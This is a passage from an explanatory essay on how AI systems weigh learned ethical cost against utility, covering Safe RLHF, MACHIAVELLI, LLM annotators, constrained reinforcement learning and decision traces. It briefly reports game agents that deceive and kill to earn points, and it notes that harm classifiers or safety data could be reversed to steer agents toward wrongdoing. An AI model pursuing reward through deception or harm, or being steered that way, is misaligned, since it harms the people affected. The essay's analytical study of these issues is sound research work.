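Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and collected new judgements each time. The cost model ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs in the same order as the annotators did. It predicted the safety label correctly for 96% of responses in the first round and 85% to 86% in the later rounds. From the second round, the researchers added prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers, which may have made the labels harder to predict. Annotators judged 53.08% of the language model's responses to a set of test prompts harmful before the first round and 2.45% after the third.

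Keeping harm separate seems to have helped. Training the language model on one overall preference instead made it more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less.

Later work has kept the separate cost. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and reported that a model trained on both kinds of judgement did significantly better on both measures. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) fits its cost model to the same mixture of comparisons and safety labels. An extension, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to stay within its limit on harm. Such a guarantee would be valuable where mistakes are dangerous, but if a learned cost defines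 the limit, it covers only predicted harm. A language model could stay within the limit while doing harm that the cost model misses.

### What one unit of learned cost means

If the cost model gives a response a cost of 2, it predicts an 88% chance that an annotator would label the response harmful, since σ(2) is 0.88. It doesn't predict how much harm the response would do. If half the annotators consider a response catastrophic and the other half consider it harmless, its cost will be near zero. A response that all of them find slightly dubious will also have a cost near zero if half of them label it harmful.

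The rankings reflect severity only through their order. Suppose 95% of annotators say that a bruise is worse than no injury, and 95% say that death is worse than a bruise. From those comparisons alone, the model puts a bruise 2.9 units above no injury and death 2.9 units above a bruise. The distances depend on how many people agree with each ranking, so death appears only twice as bad as a bruise.

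When a rule multiplies a cost learned from human judgements by a weight λ, λ is the utility worth giving up for a change in how widely people would condemn an action. It doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of injury. A report could reduce the confusion by converting the score back to a probability. A reviewer learns more from "About 88% of annotators would call this harmful" than from "ethical cost: 2", provided that the probability is accurate.

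### When annotators disagree

The annotators for Safe RLHF often disagreed with each other. Asking them about safety and helpfulness separately raised agreement only modestly, from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 66.5% on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness.

Disagreement among annotators also limits how accurate a cost model can be. Suppose two annotators would rank 66.5% of pairs in the same order. A model that always predicted the majority view would then match an individual annotator at most 79% of the time. It would reach 79% if every pair were equally contentious, but only 67% if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The cost model's 74% to 76% lies between these figures, so its remaining errors may come mostly from disagreement among people, which a larger model couldn't remove.

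The annotators were also a selected group. Dai and colleagues' data contractor began with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' own answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. They didn't demand complete agreement, partly because they feared adding more of their own biases. The resulting cost is still partly a prediction of what the researchers would say, though these checks are ordinary quality control and careless labels would be worse.

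### MACHIAVELLI: annotated wrongs beside game points

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, measures an agent's harms alongside its success. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios. An agent reads each scenario, picks an action from a list and earns points for reaching its goals. Annotations record 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, theft and killing, as well as when the agent makes other characters worse off and how much power it gains. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained without ethical restrictions achieved the most and behaved worst, and that GPT-4 also faced a sharp tradeoff between ethics and success.

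Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran a similar comparison on ten of the games. They also fitted a classifier to the labels for each kind of wrong and used it to steer already trained agents. A setting α determines the classifier's influence. At 0 the classifier has no effect, and at 1 it alone determines the agent's choice.

The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and wrongs on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 100.

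| Agent | Points | All violations | Killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for predicted wrongs | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Steered by a classifier, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Steered by a classifier, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

Each agent is steered away from one kind of wrong at a time, so the killings column covers agents steered away from killing, while the violations column averages over agents steered away from different wrongs.

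Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their steering produces more ethical behaviour than the penalty used in training. Steering does lead to fewer total violations, but only by a small margin, and the agent loses 47% of its points at α = 0.5, compared with about 7% under the penalty. An agent that picks actions at random commits no more violations than the agent steered at α = 0.5, so some of the improvement may come from pursuing the goals less effectively. Full steering against killing is more impressive because it halves a random agent's rate of killing, though the steered agent then earns no more points than the random one. Steering also lets a user target a particular wrong without retraining the agent.

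The total for violations counts a lie and a killing as one each. Steering agents away from killing and physical harm tended to come with more deception and spying, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative. An agent that lies to a guard instead of killing him has improved, but its total stays the same. The benchmark's count of harm to other characters has a similar weakness, because it records how often the agent made someone worse off, not by how much.

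The classifiers can also steer an agent towards violations. When Mujtaba and colleagues used them this way on agents trained with the penalty, killing and deception rose close to the levels of agents trained for points alone. Dai and colleagues warn that someone could similarly use their published data to train a harmful language model by reversing the objective. An attacker could misuse any accurate measure of ethical cost by maximising it.

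### Rare wrongs and calibration

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often violations occur, so that among actions given an 80% chance of being a violation, about 80% are. High accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration, especially when violations are rare.

Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers have an average accuracy of 88.8% and detect 89.6% of the wrongs. But their data contain only about 100 examples of killing, against nearly 20,000 choices without it. At those proportions, a classifier with the average error rates would catch about 90 killings and raise more than 2,200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct.

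The researchers trained the classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative examples to keep them from missing rare wrongs. The scores for killing are therefore calibrated as if half of all choices involved it. If the true figure is one in 200, a raw score of 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 4%. This inflation doesn't harm the steering, because it affects every available action alike and the agent only compares actions with one another. But it would seriously mislead a manager, who would read "90%" in a report as near certainty. A designer who knows how common the wrong is can correct the figure, but has to remember to do it.

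The classifiers were also not trained on contested cases, because the researchers discarded the records on which annotators had not reached a consensus. A designer who wants to report ethical cost would do better to keep those records, since reviewers most need a warning when people disagree.

### Whether fitted models capture how people decide

Many researchers model moral choices by scoring each option with a weighted sum of its features, $S=\sum_i w_ix_i$. If the choice is which patient should get a kidney, the features $x_i$ might be the years of life the patient would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of dependants. The patient with the higher score gets the kidney. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about such choices. Many of the interviewees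 reasoned in ways that a weighted sum can't represent.

One participant thought a child losing a parent was an enormous loss whether there was one child or two, so they cared only about whether a patient had dependants. In a weighted sum, the second child has to add as much as the first. Other participants counted time on the waiting list only when it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Another compared the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependants only if those were close. Half of the participants used thresholds or other transformations of this kind.

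Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining their reasons. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, but then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change them. Two of the comparisons came from an earlier study in which many people gave a different answer when they saw the same scenario again. If people's answers can change even when the wording stays the same, a dataset with one answer per person will record some passing opinions as settled values.

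Keswani and colleagues argue for models fitted to individuals, because people differed in which considerations they valued and how they combined them. They also recognise that more flexible models would have drawbacks. Sets of if-then rules can handle thresholds but may grow unmanageably large, while neural networks can fit complicated patterns but are hard to inspect.

The study gives good reason to doubt the weights in a fitted model, but weaker reason to doubt its predictions. Keswani and colleagues didn't fit any models to the interviews, and they chose two of the three comparisons because people find them difficult. People may also describe their own reasoning inaccurately, and some participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. A weighted sum might still predict most easy choices correctly. But a report that explains an ethical cost by listing weights,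 such as 3 for each dependant, may describe a way of thinking that none of the annotators used.

### Predicted disapproval and harm

Some participants in the kidney study would count smoking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for their past behaviour. If annotators have both reasons in mind, a model fitted to their choices will learn a single weight for smoking that combines a forecast of harm with a penalty for bad conduct. Such a model learns how much people would disapprove of a choice, whatever their reasons.

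Annotators' disapproval can differ from actual harm. The 14 categories in Safe RLHF include "Controversial Topics, Politics", so an annotator could label a discussion of a divisive subject unsafe even if it hurts nobody. Annotators also read the text of a response without seeing what happens to the user afterwards, so a confident but wrong drug dose may look safe to an annotator without medical training.

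The safety labels have no baseline either. Annotators judge what a response contains, not whether it leaves anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Instructions for picking a lock may get the same label whether or not the user could find them in any library. Adding annotators wouldn't fix this. In the earlier example of two treatments with the same recovery rate, a thousand people could read that a patient died after treatment and still not know whether the treatment caused the death.

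Disapproval is useful evidence about the part of ethical cost that isn't harm. When someone breaks a promise and nobody suffers for it, the considered judgement of informed people may be the best guide to how serious the breach was. For physical injuries, accident records or a causal model would usually be better. A report that uses a learned cost should label it "predicted disapproval" and describe the people whose disapproval it predicts.

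### When a language model supplies the judgement

Human labels are expensive, so some designers ask a language model to judge instead. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu of Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation compared how models and people respond when important values conflict. In April 2025, they took an experiment that other researchers had designed for people and ran it 15 times each on GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

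A "taboo" tradeoff is between a sacred value, such as worker safety, and an ordinary one, such as profit. A "routine" tradeoff is between two ordinary values, and a "tragic" one is between two sacred values. In one of the tragic cases, the head of a company can afford safer factories or less pollution, but not both. The models marked each choice on a scale with a neutral midpoint and then rated how difficult the decision was.

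| Tradeoff | Average difficulty | Option 1 | Neutral | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

The models rated the tragic choices about as difficult as the routine ones, but in 52 of 60 trials they chose the same side, favouring worker safety or flood prevention. People in earlier studies split roughly evenly on such choices. Hubbard and colleagues describe this as greater certainty than people have, and worry that users will trust a model that appears to struggle with a decision when its choice is almost fixed.

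"Certainty" here means that the answers were uniform. The experiment didn't test whether the models' stated confidence was accurate. The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks, because 15 runs of one model are more like one person answering 15 times than 15 people answering once. Some of the uniformity may come from a tendency to pick the first option. Worker safety and flood prevention were both option 1, and in the routine cases the models picked option 1 in 26 of the 29 trials where they took a side. Still, four models from different companies leaned the same way on questions that divide people. If a designer used them as annotators, their agreement would make a contested judgement look settled. Their difficulty ratings may not correct this impression, since a model can rate a choice as hard and still make it the same way nearly every time. A separate test is needed to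 find out whether a stated score influences a model's choice.

Models may also choose differently in a questionnaire than when they carry out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent can't fully serve two values at once. The task description doesn't mention the conflict, so it emerges only as the agent works. When the researchers gave models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two formats.

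For each task, psychologists checked two model solutions, one favouring each value, and a scoring guide based on them. A language model then used the guide to score the agent's behaviour from 0 to 2 on several points for each value. Dong and colleagues ranked the values with the same kind of formula that Safe RLHF uses to rank responses.

Most of the 14 models tested had similar priorities. On a list of everyday values, family loyalty had the highest average score, 7.54, and privacy had the lowest, 3.59. Privacy was among the bottom two priorities for every model, which is worrying if one wants an agent to look after personal data. The scores don't measure ethical cost, though, because the scoring deliberately treats both values in a conflict as equally legitimate. A low score for privacy means that agents tended to favour something else, not that they wronged anybody.

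The priorities also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. Dong and colleagues ran three of the models in four harnesses and compared each model's score for each value across them. The scores varied by more than 1 point in 74% of these comparisons and by more than 2 in 26%. Conformity ranked seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values in a basic harness and second in OpenClaw. The same harness could also shift different models' scores in opposite directions, so no standard correction for it would work.

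Operators can also change the priorities on purpose. The researchers gave each of the three models a target order for five moral values, chosen to be as different as possible from its usual one. When they put the order in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the intended place. When they built it into the harness as a "skill", the average was 3.7 with the best harness for each model, and GPT-5.4 matched the target order exactly. A company that uses an agent's own judgements as the ethical cost could therefore alter those judgements without retraining the model, so the report should record the harness and its instructions along with the model's name.

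## Rules for choosing when utility and ethical cost are both reported

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take any of four routes, and we trust the estimates of utility and ethical cost for each. Utility here means task value alone, so the two don't overlap. The last three columns give each route's score under a rule that subtracts λ times the ethical cost from the utility.

| Route | Utility | Ethical cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 3 | λ = 8 |
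|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 94 | 64 | 4 |
| B | 92 | 4 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 3 | 78.5 | 71 | 56 |

No route beats another on both measures, because every gain in utility comes with a higher ethical cost. The vehicle still has to take one, and sensible rules lead to different choices. A weighted sum can select A, B or C, depending on the weights. A limit of 3 on ethical cost selects D, and a rule that puts ethical cost first selects C.

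### Weighted sums

The weighted sum picks A when λ is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 5.5, and C when it is above 5.5. A has 8 more units of utility and 8 more units of harm than B, so the rule switches from A to B at λ = 1, where a unit of harm is worth one unit of utility. B has 22 more units of utility and 4 more units of harm than C, so the rule switches from B to C at λ = 22/4 = 5.5.

No value of λ makes D the best choice, because D beats C only when λ is below 3.3 and beats B only when λ is above 12. Yet D is Pareto-optimal, since no other route has at least as much utility and no more harm. On a graph of utility against ethical cost, D lies below the straight line from C to B, and a weighted sum can't pick an option in that position. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) note in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that the same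 is true of systems that learn by trial and error. Trying every possible weight finds only the options on the convex hull, which is the outer edge of the plotted options.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the units of harm represent. Someone who prefers D to C accepts 3 units of harm for 10 units of utility. B would give them 12 more units of utility for one more unit of harm, and it seems odd to refuse. That argument is strong if every unit of harm is alike, but much weaker if the fourth unit is of a different kind, for instance if it is an injury and the first three are only noise and delay. A manager might then have a good reason to choose D, and no value of λ would express it.

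The designer usually sets λ, and a small mistake can matter a great deal. Moving λ from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the harm from 12 to 4, while moving it from 2 to 5 changes nothing. Reporting the range of λ over which the choice stays the same would help people who disagree about the exact weight see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

### Limits and the Lagrange multiplier

With a limit on ethical cost, the system rules out every option above the limit and picks the most useful of the rest. If the limit is 3, the vehicle takes D.

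Regulators, customers or the public may find a limit easier to discuss than a weight, because it is in units of harm and they don't have to decide how much utility offsets each unit. But a limit ignores differences in harm among the options it allows. With a limit of 12, the vehicle takes route A, which does three times as much harm as B for 8 more units of utility. With a limit of 2, it has to take C. If every route exceeded the limit, the designers would need a fallback, such as minimising harm alone.

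Limits and weights are closely connected. Let $V(d)$ be the highest utility available under a limit of $d$. The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which $V$ rises as the limit is relaxed:

$$\lambda=\frac{dV}{dd}$$

Suppose the vehicle can choose any speed, and a speed that does harm $c$ has a utility of $40\sqrt{c}$. If harm is limited to 4, the best utility is 80. Raising the limit to 5 increases the best utility to about 89.4, a gain of about 9.4. The exact rate of gain at a limit of 4 is $20/\sqrt{4}=10$ units of utility per unit of harm. The vehicle would pick the same speed if we replaced the limit with a weighted sum using λ = 10, because $40\sqrt{c}-10c$ is highest when $c$ is 4. A public body could therefore set the limit and use λ to see how much utility is lost, at the margin, per unit of harm prevented.

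This reading fails for the four routes because the best utility rises in jumps rather than at a single rate. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 adds 10 units of utility, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 12, but raising it from 3 to 3.5 or from 4 to 5 adds nothing. If a designer used the gain of 12 between 3 and 4 as λ, the vehicle would take C, which would score 70, over D and B, which would each score 44.

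A lottery between options restores the multiplier. If the vehicle takes B on three days out of four and C on the other, its average harm is 3 and its average utility is 86.5, which is better than D's 80. With such mixtures, raising the limit by one unit adds 5.5 units of utility until the limit reaches 4, and then 1 unit until it reaches 12. These two rates are the values of λ at which the weighted sum changed its choice. But the vehicle does 4 units of harm on three days out of four, so it keeps to the limit of 3 only on average. That may be acceptable for a limit on pollution, but it is harder to accept if the limit represents what any one person can be asked to bear.

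### Decisions that unfold over time

A real vehicle makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. At each moment the system is in some state, such as on a certain road at a certain speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy determines what the system does in each state. The policy's value is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

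*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers add ethics to such a system as a further reward beside profit or efficiency. Others give no reward for ethical behaviour but may penalise unethical behaviour, which the review classes as a form of constrained learning. In a constrained Markov decision process, the system has a separate running total of costs and must solve

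$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of policy π, $J_C$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the limit.

Li and Okhrin trained their driving system with a common method for such problems. It gives the system the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusts λ during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\bigr)$$

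Here $\hat C$ is the average cost in recent attempts and η controls the size of each adjustment.

If we apply the method to the four routes with a limit of 3, λ rises while the vehicle takes A and then B. Once λ passes 5.5, the vehicle switches to C, its cost drops to zero, and λ falls until the vehicle switches back to B. It ends up taking B about three quarters of the time and never takes D. This mix of B and C is the lottery, and the vehicle exceeds the limit on most days.

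Singh and colleagues looked for this problem in Craftax, a survival game in which a software agent gathers resources and fights. In one version, killing harmless creatures, which are easy food, counts as wrong. An agent with no ethical training scored 37.1 and killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of games. Agents that almost never killed these creatures scored about 31, around 16% lower.

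To keep each game within a limit, the researchers trained one agent on the following utility, where $R$ is the game score, $v$ is the number of kills and $k$ is the number allowed:

$$u=\sigma\bigl(12(k+0.5-v)\bigr)R-v$$

Here σ is the function from the Safe RLHF cost model. It leaves the game score almost intact up to the allowance and removes almost all of it above that. With one kill allowed, an agent that scores 34 gets about 32.9 if it kills once and about −1.9 if it kills twice. The agent maximises the average of $u$ over games, so a game without kills can't make up for one that exceeds the allowance. The table compares this agent with one trained to average no more than half a kill per game and one trained on a weighted sum.

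| Rule used in training | Game score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one kill in each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit of half a kill on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues regard the comparison as favorable to the weighted sum, because the weighted-sum agent had the highest score. But it earned some of that score by killing more often overall, so we would expect its worst games to be worse too. Its penalty was also too small to deter it reliably, because it lost in effect one point per kill, when a kill was worth about 2.5 points.

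The difference between the two limits is small in this version of the game. It was much larger in another version, where each unit of wood above an allowance of eight counted as a violation. In that version, 10% of games had more than one violation under the per-game limit, compared with 55% under the average limit. One of the training runs failed in that version, and there were only three runs of each kind, all in a single game. But the per-game limit doesn't seem to have lowered the average score, so it is attractive when good conduct on one day can't repair harm done on another.

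### What an ethical rule costs in utility

The price of morality, as Svegliato and colleagues define it, compares the best policy that obeys an ethical rule with the best policy overall:

$$\psi=\max_s\bigl|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\bigr|$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of policy π starting from state $s$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy with no ethical rule, and $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best one that obeys rule ρ. The price is the largest loss in value from any starting state, so a rule that loses little from almost every state can still have a high price if it loses a lot from one. The four-route example has only one starting state. A limit of 3 has a price of 20 because the best route within the limit, D, has a utility of 80, while the best route without it, A, has 100.

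Their self-driving car could follow any of three ethical frameworks, each a simplified version of a moral theory:

- Under divine command theory, the car may take no action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, such as driving at high speed.
- Under prima facie duties, neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- Under virtue ethics, the car may do only what a moral exemplar has done in the same state.

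The table gives the price of morality on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy.

| Framework and setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands: no high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Commands: also no normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties: tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties: tolerance of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
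| Duties: tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue: also avoids highways and busy places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The losses range from 7.15% to 94.43%, and the settings explain more of this range than the choice of moral theory does. The stricter set of commands and the cautious examples have identical losses on all three journeys, even though one comes from a list of prohibitions and the other from imitating good drivers.

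The rows for duties also give a rough Lagrange multiplier. On the first journey, raising the tolerance from 3 to 6 cuts the utility loss by 4.11 percentage points, or about 1.4 points per unit of penalty, and raising it from 6 to 9 cuts the loss at about the same rate. On the third journey, the same two increases cut the loss by only about 1.0 and 0.8 points per unit. A city that wanted stricter driving could use such figures to estimate how much it would slow traffic.

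In this approach, developers choose the forbidden states, penalties, tolerance and exemplars, and any of these choices can go wrong. On a real road, almost every action has some chance of leading to a forbidden state, so an absolute ban could leave the car with no permitted action. If an exemplar never encountered an ambulance, the car gets no guidance from that exemplar about ambulances. If the tolerance is too generous, the car can neglect its duties to go faster. Svegliato and colleagues call a system unrealizable if no policy satisfies its rule, and advise developers to rethink the moral requirements or the model when this happens. They also suggest that developers whose stakeholders disagree could require the system to satisfy several frameworks, though each extra framework makes an unrealizable system more likely.

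The researchers set the tolerance for the seven experts who did better with a separate ethical specification than with an edited reward function. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey in expectation. The experts had experience with Markov decision processes but none with ethics. So the study offers limited evidence that engineers can encode a limit correctly once somebody has set it, but it didn't test whether they would set a good limit themselves.

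### Putting ethical cost first

A priority rule compares options on ethical cost and uses utility only to break ties, so it picks C. Few people would consider C a reasonable choice if the vehicle had a fifth route with a utility of 99 and an ethical cost of 0.01, but the rule would still pick C. A rule that compares utility first picks A.

A large enough weight can make a weighted sum behave like a priority rule, and Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, describes a way to compute one. He starts with a Markov decision process that has a reward $R_0$ for the agent's own goal, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking norms and a reward $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts. An ethical policy is one that collects as much ethical reward as possible. The designer then gives the agent a single reward,

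$$R_0+w(R_N+R_E)$$

and needs a weight $w$ at which the agent does best by being ethical. The method has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are best for some weight, or enough of them to include an ethical one. This is part of the convex hull.
2. Among these, pick the policy that collects the most ethical reward.
3. Compare it with the others to find the weight at which it beats them all.

Of the four routes, A, B and C are on the convex hull, and C is the ethical choice. C ties with A at a weight of 30/12 = 2.5 and with B at 22/4 = 5.5, so weights above 5.5, and only those, guarantee C. We can ignore D because C already beats it at any weight above 3.3.

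This removes the guesswork from choosing a weight, but the guarantee holds only if an ethical policy is possible. The theorem also covers only the agent's best policy, so an agent that is still learning may still misbehave. The weight is right only for the options used to calculate it. If a fifth route opens with a utility of 95 and an ethical cost of 0.5, a weight of 6 gives it a score of 92, and the vehicle takes it instead of C. Most people would welcome that choice, but it would break a designer's promise of zero harm even though nothing in the vehicle had changed.

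The designer still decides which acts earn ethical rewards and penalties. In one of Rodríguez Soto's examples, two agents encounter litter in their path and are rewarded for putting it in a bin. They learn to do this even though it slows them down. The same method would find a weight for a badly written norm just as easily.

### Ranking several duties

MoralityGym, the benchmark from Rosen and colleagues, contains 98 variations on the trolley problem in which an agent tries to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals and robots. The researchers rank the norms and turn the ranking into weights. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has a weight of

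$$w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ge i}w_j\Bigr)$$

where β is the smallest difference in compliance that should count. With β = 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1. With seven norms, as in the longest ranking tested, the top weight would be about 2.1 trillion.

In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can switch it to a track where it kills three, or push one person in front of it and save the five. Suppose that not harming anyone personally ranks above minimising deaths. The score for each action is a weighted average of how well it meets the two norms:

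| Action | Deaths | No personal harm | Fewest deaths | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Switch the trolley | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

The ranking works as intended, since switching the trolley comes out best. But a reader who saw only a score of 0.995 would think the agent had behaved almost perfectly, when it had let five people die. Reversing the order of the two norms makes pushing the person the best action, with a score of about 0.80. A report on a ranked system should therefore give the ranking and the agent's compliance with each norm.

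Whoever sets β decides how strict the ranking is. In the trolley example, a plan with a 0.1% chance of personally harming someone loses 0.2 on the top norm before averaging, and saving two more people gains 0.4 on the lower norm, so the plan would be acceptable. A much smaller β would rule it out, as strict priority would.

Rosen and colleagues trained several agents on these scenarios. One used a weighted sum of task reward and moral cost, with the tradeoff set by what the researchers call expert reward shaping. It had the best score in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking they list. An agent trained with a limit and a Lagrange multiplier scored lower than a random agent in 13 of the 14. Another limit-based method did better, but it still scored below the random agent in one scenario with a self-sacrifice option (0.849 versus 0.955).

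These results should caution anyone who prefers limits on theoretical grounds, because a limit is of little use if training doesn't produce an agent that respects it. The scoring may favour the weighted sum, though, since an agent with a limit gains nothing by reducing its moral cost further once it is within the limit. The training signal was also weak because it counted only the first breach in each episode of a norm against a particular act. An agent that had already pushed one person could therefore push another without adding to its moral cost under that norm.

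Strict rankings also can't represent two duties of equal force, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge. In Sophie's choice between her children, a strict ranking would have to put one of the two duties first.

The rescue simulation in *Moral Rebel Agents* combines filters with a utility score. A vehicle has orders to save one victim before a deadline and may come across other victims on the way. The simulation ran five designs on the same 1,000 random maps. The "amoral" design only follows orders. The "utilitarian" design diverts to other victims when this raises its score, and the "deontic" design follows orders but keeps out of hazard zones. A combined design diverts only to victims outside hazard zones. The "dutiful" design also requires that the assigned victim still be reachable in time.

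When crossing a hazard zone took extra time, the deontic design saved the assigned victim in 81.3% of runs and the amoral one in only 72.6%, so obeying the norm made the agent better at its task. The researchers then removed the time penalty:

| Design | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Combined | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |

Without the time penalty, the ban on hazard zones leaves about 19 of every 100 assigned victims unrescued. The simulation doesn't specify whether the hazard could hurt bystanders or only damage the vehicle. The ban might be the right priority if bystanders were at risk, but if only the vehicle was, the designers have put the vehicle ahead of the victims.

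The combined design abandons the assigned victim in about half of the runs, probably because of how it calculates its score. It compares the present situation with the moment just after it picks up the nearer victim, so it misses the assigned victim's death if the detour causes it later. The dutiful design checks for this and saves more people, an average of 1.54 per run against 1.36. Adding a duty to the assigned victim helped at least partly because it made the agent look further ahead. Before ranking duties, designers should check whether a longer forecast would remove the conflict.

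People can also teach a system its ranking through particular cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The robot may have a duty to rescue someone who is drowning and a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. When it gets a case wrong, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, tells it which reason it should have acted on, and it updates its rules or their order. No one has to set a number, but the judge now has the power the designer had. If the judge's feedback puts rescue first, the robot may push one person into the river to reach the person who is drowning.

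### Showing the whole set to a person

A system can also remove every option that another option beats and let a person choose from the rest. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The system would remove a route with a utility of 75 and an ethical cost of 5, because B is better on both counts. It would keep A, B, C and D.

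This method doesn't require anyone to set a weight, a limit or a ranking in advance, and it suits options that may be on a par. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, methods for handling several objectives find the efficient tradeoffs without determining which one to deploy. A car about to hit something can't wait for a manager to decide, so for fast decisions somebody has to choose a policy from the efficient set beforehand.

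The set can also be too long to be useful, especially if the report splits ethical cost into several kinds. Among 100 options with random, unrelated scores, about 5 would be Pareto-optimal on two measures and about 14 on three. When utility and ethical cost tend to rise together, as they do for the four routes, the set will usually be even longer. Someone may then shorten it before the manager sees it, making part of the choice for the manager.

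The manager's choice still implies something about the weight λ. Picking B is consistent with any λ from 1 to 5.5, and picking A implies that λ is at most 1. If the manager picks A on Monday and C on Tuesday from the same four routes, no single weight fits both decisions, which is a reason to ask what changed. A manager who picks D every time isn't using a weight. They may have a limit of 3 in mind, which the designers could write down.

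## What a decision trace records and what the law requires

Suppose the delivery vehicle takes route B, reporting a utility of 92 and an ethical cost of 4. A reviewer who sees only those two numbers can't tell whether a harmless route was available, who bore the harm, or who decided how much the harm should count. A decision trace has to record all three. Robot recorders, logging standards and several laws each cover part of this information.

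### The fields of a trace

The sample record below covers the choice of B under a weighted sum with λ = 3. The utilities and ethical costs are those of the four routes, and the other details are fictional. Brackets give the range of each estimate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Route for one delivery, 6 October 2026, 08:12 |
| Options considered | A, B, C and D; the planner discarded routes longer than 40 minutes before scoring |
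| Utility (task value alone) | A 100 (95–104), B 92 (88–95), C 70 (66–73), D 80 (77–83) |
| Ethical cost (expected harm; no broken duty found) | A 12 (8–20), B 4 (2–6), C 0 (0–1), D 3 (2–4) |
| People affected by B | Cyclists on Mill Lane and about 40 residents |
| Baseline for harm | The vehicle stays at the depot |
| Choice rule | Highest utility minus λ times ethical cost |
| Weight, and who set it | λ = 3, set by the company's safety board on 1 September 2026; B wins for any λ between 1 and 5.5 |
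| Score of the chosen option | B 80 |
| Rejected options | D 71, C 70, A 64 |
| Human approval | The fleet manager approved the rule; nobody reviewed this trip |
| Apology or repair owed | None identified |
| Versions | Planner 4.2, risk model 1.9, map of 5 October 2026 |

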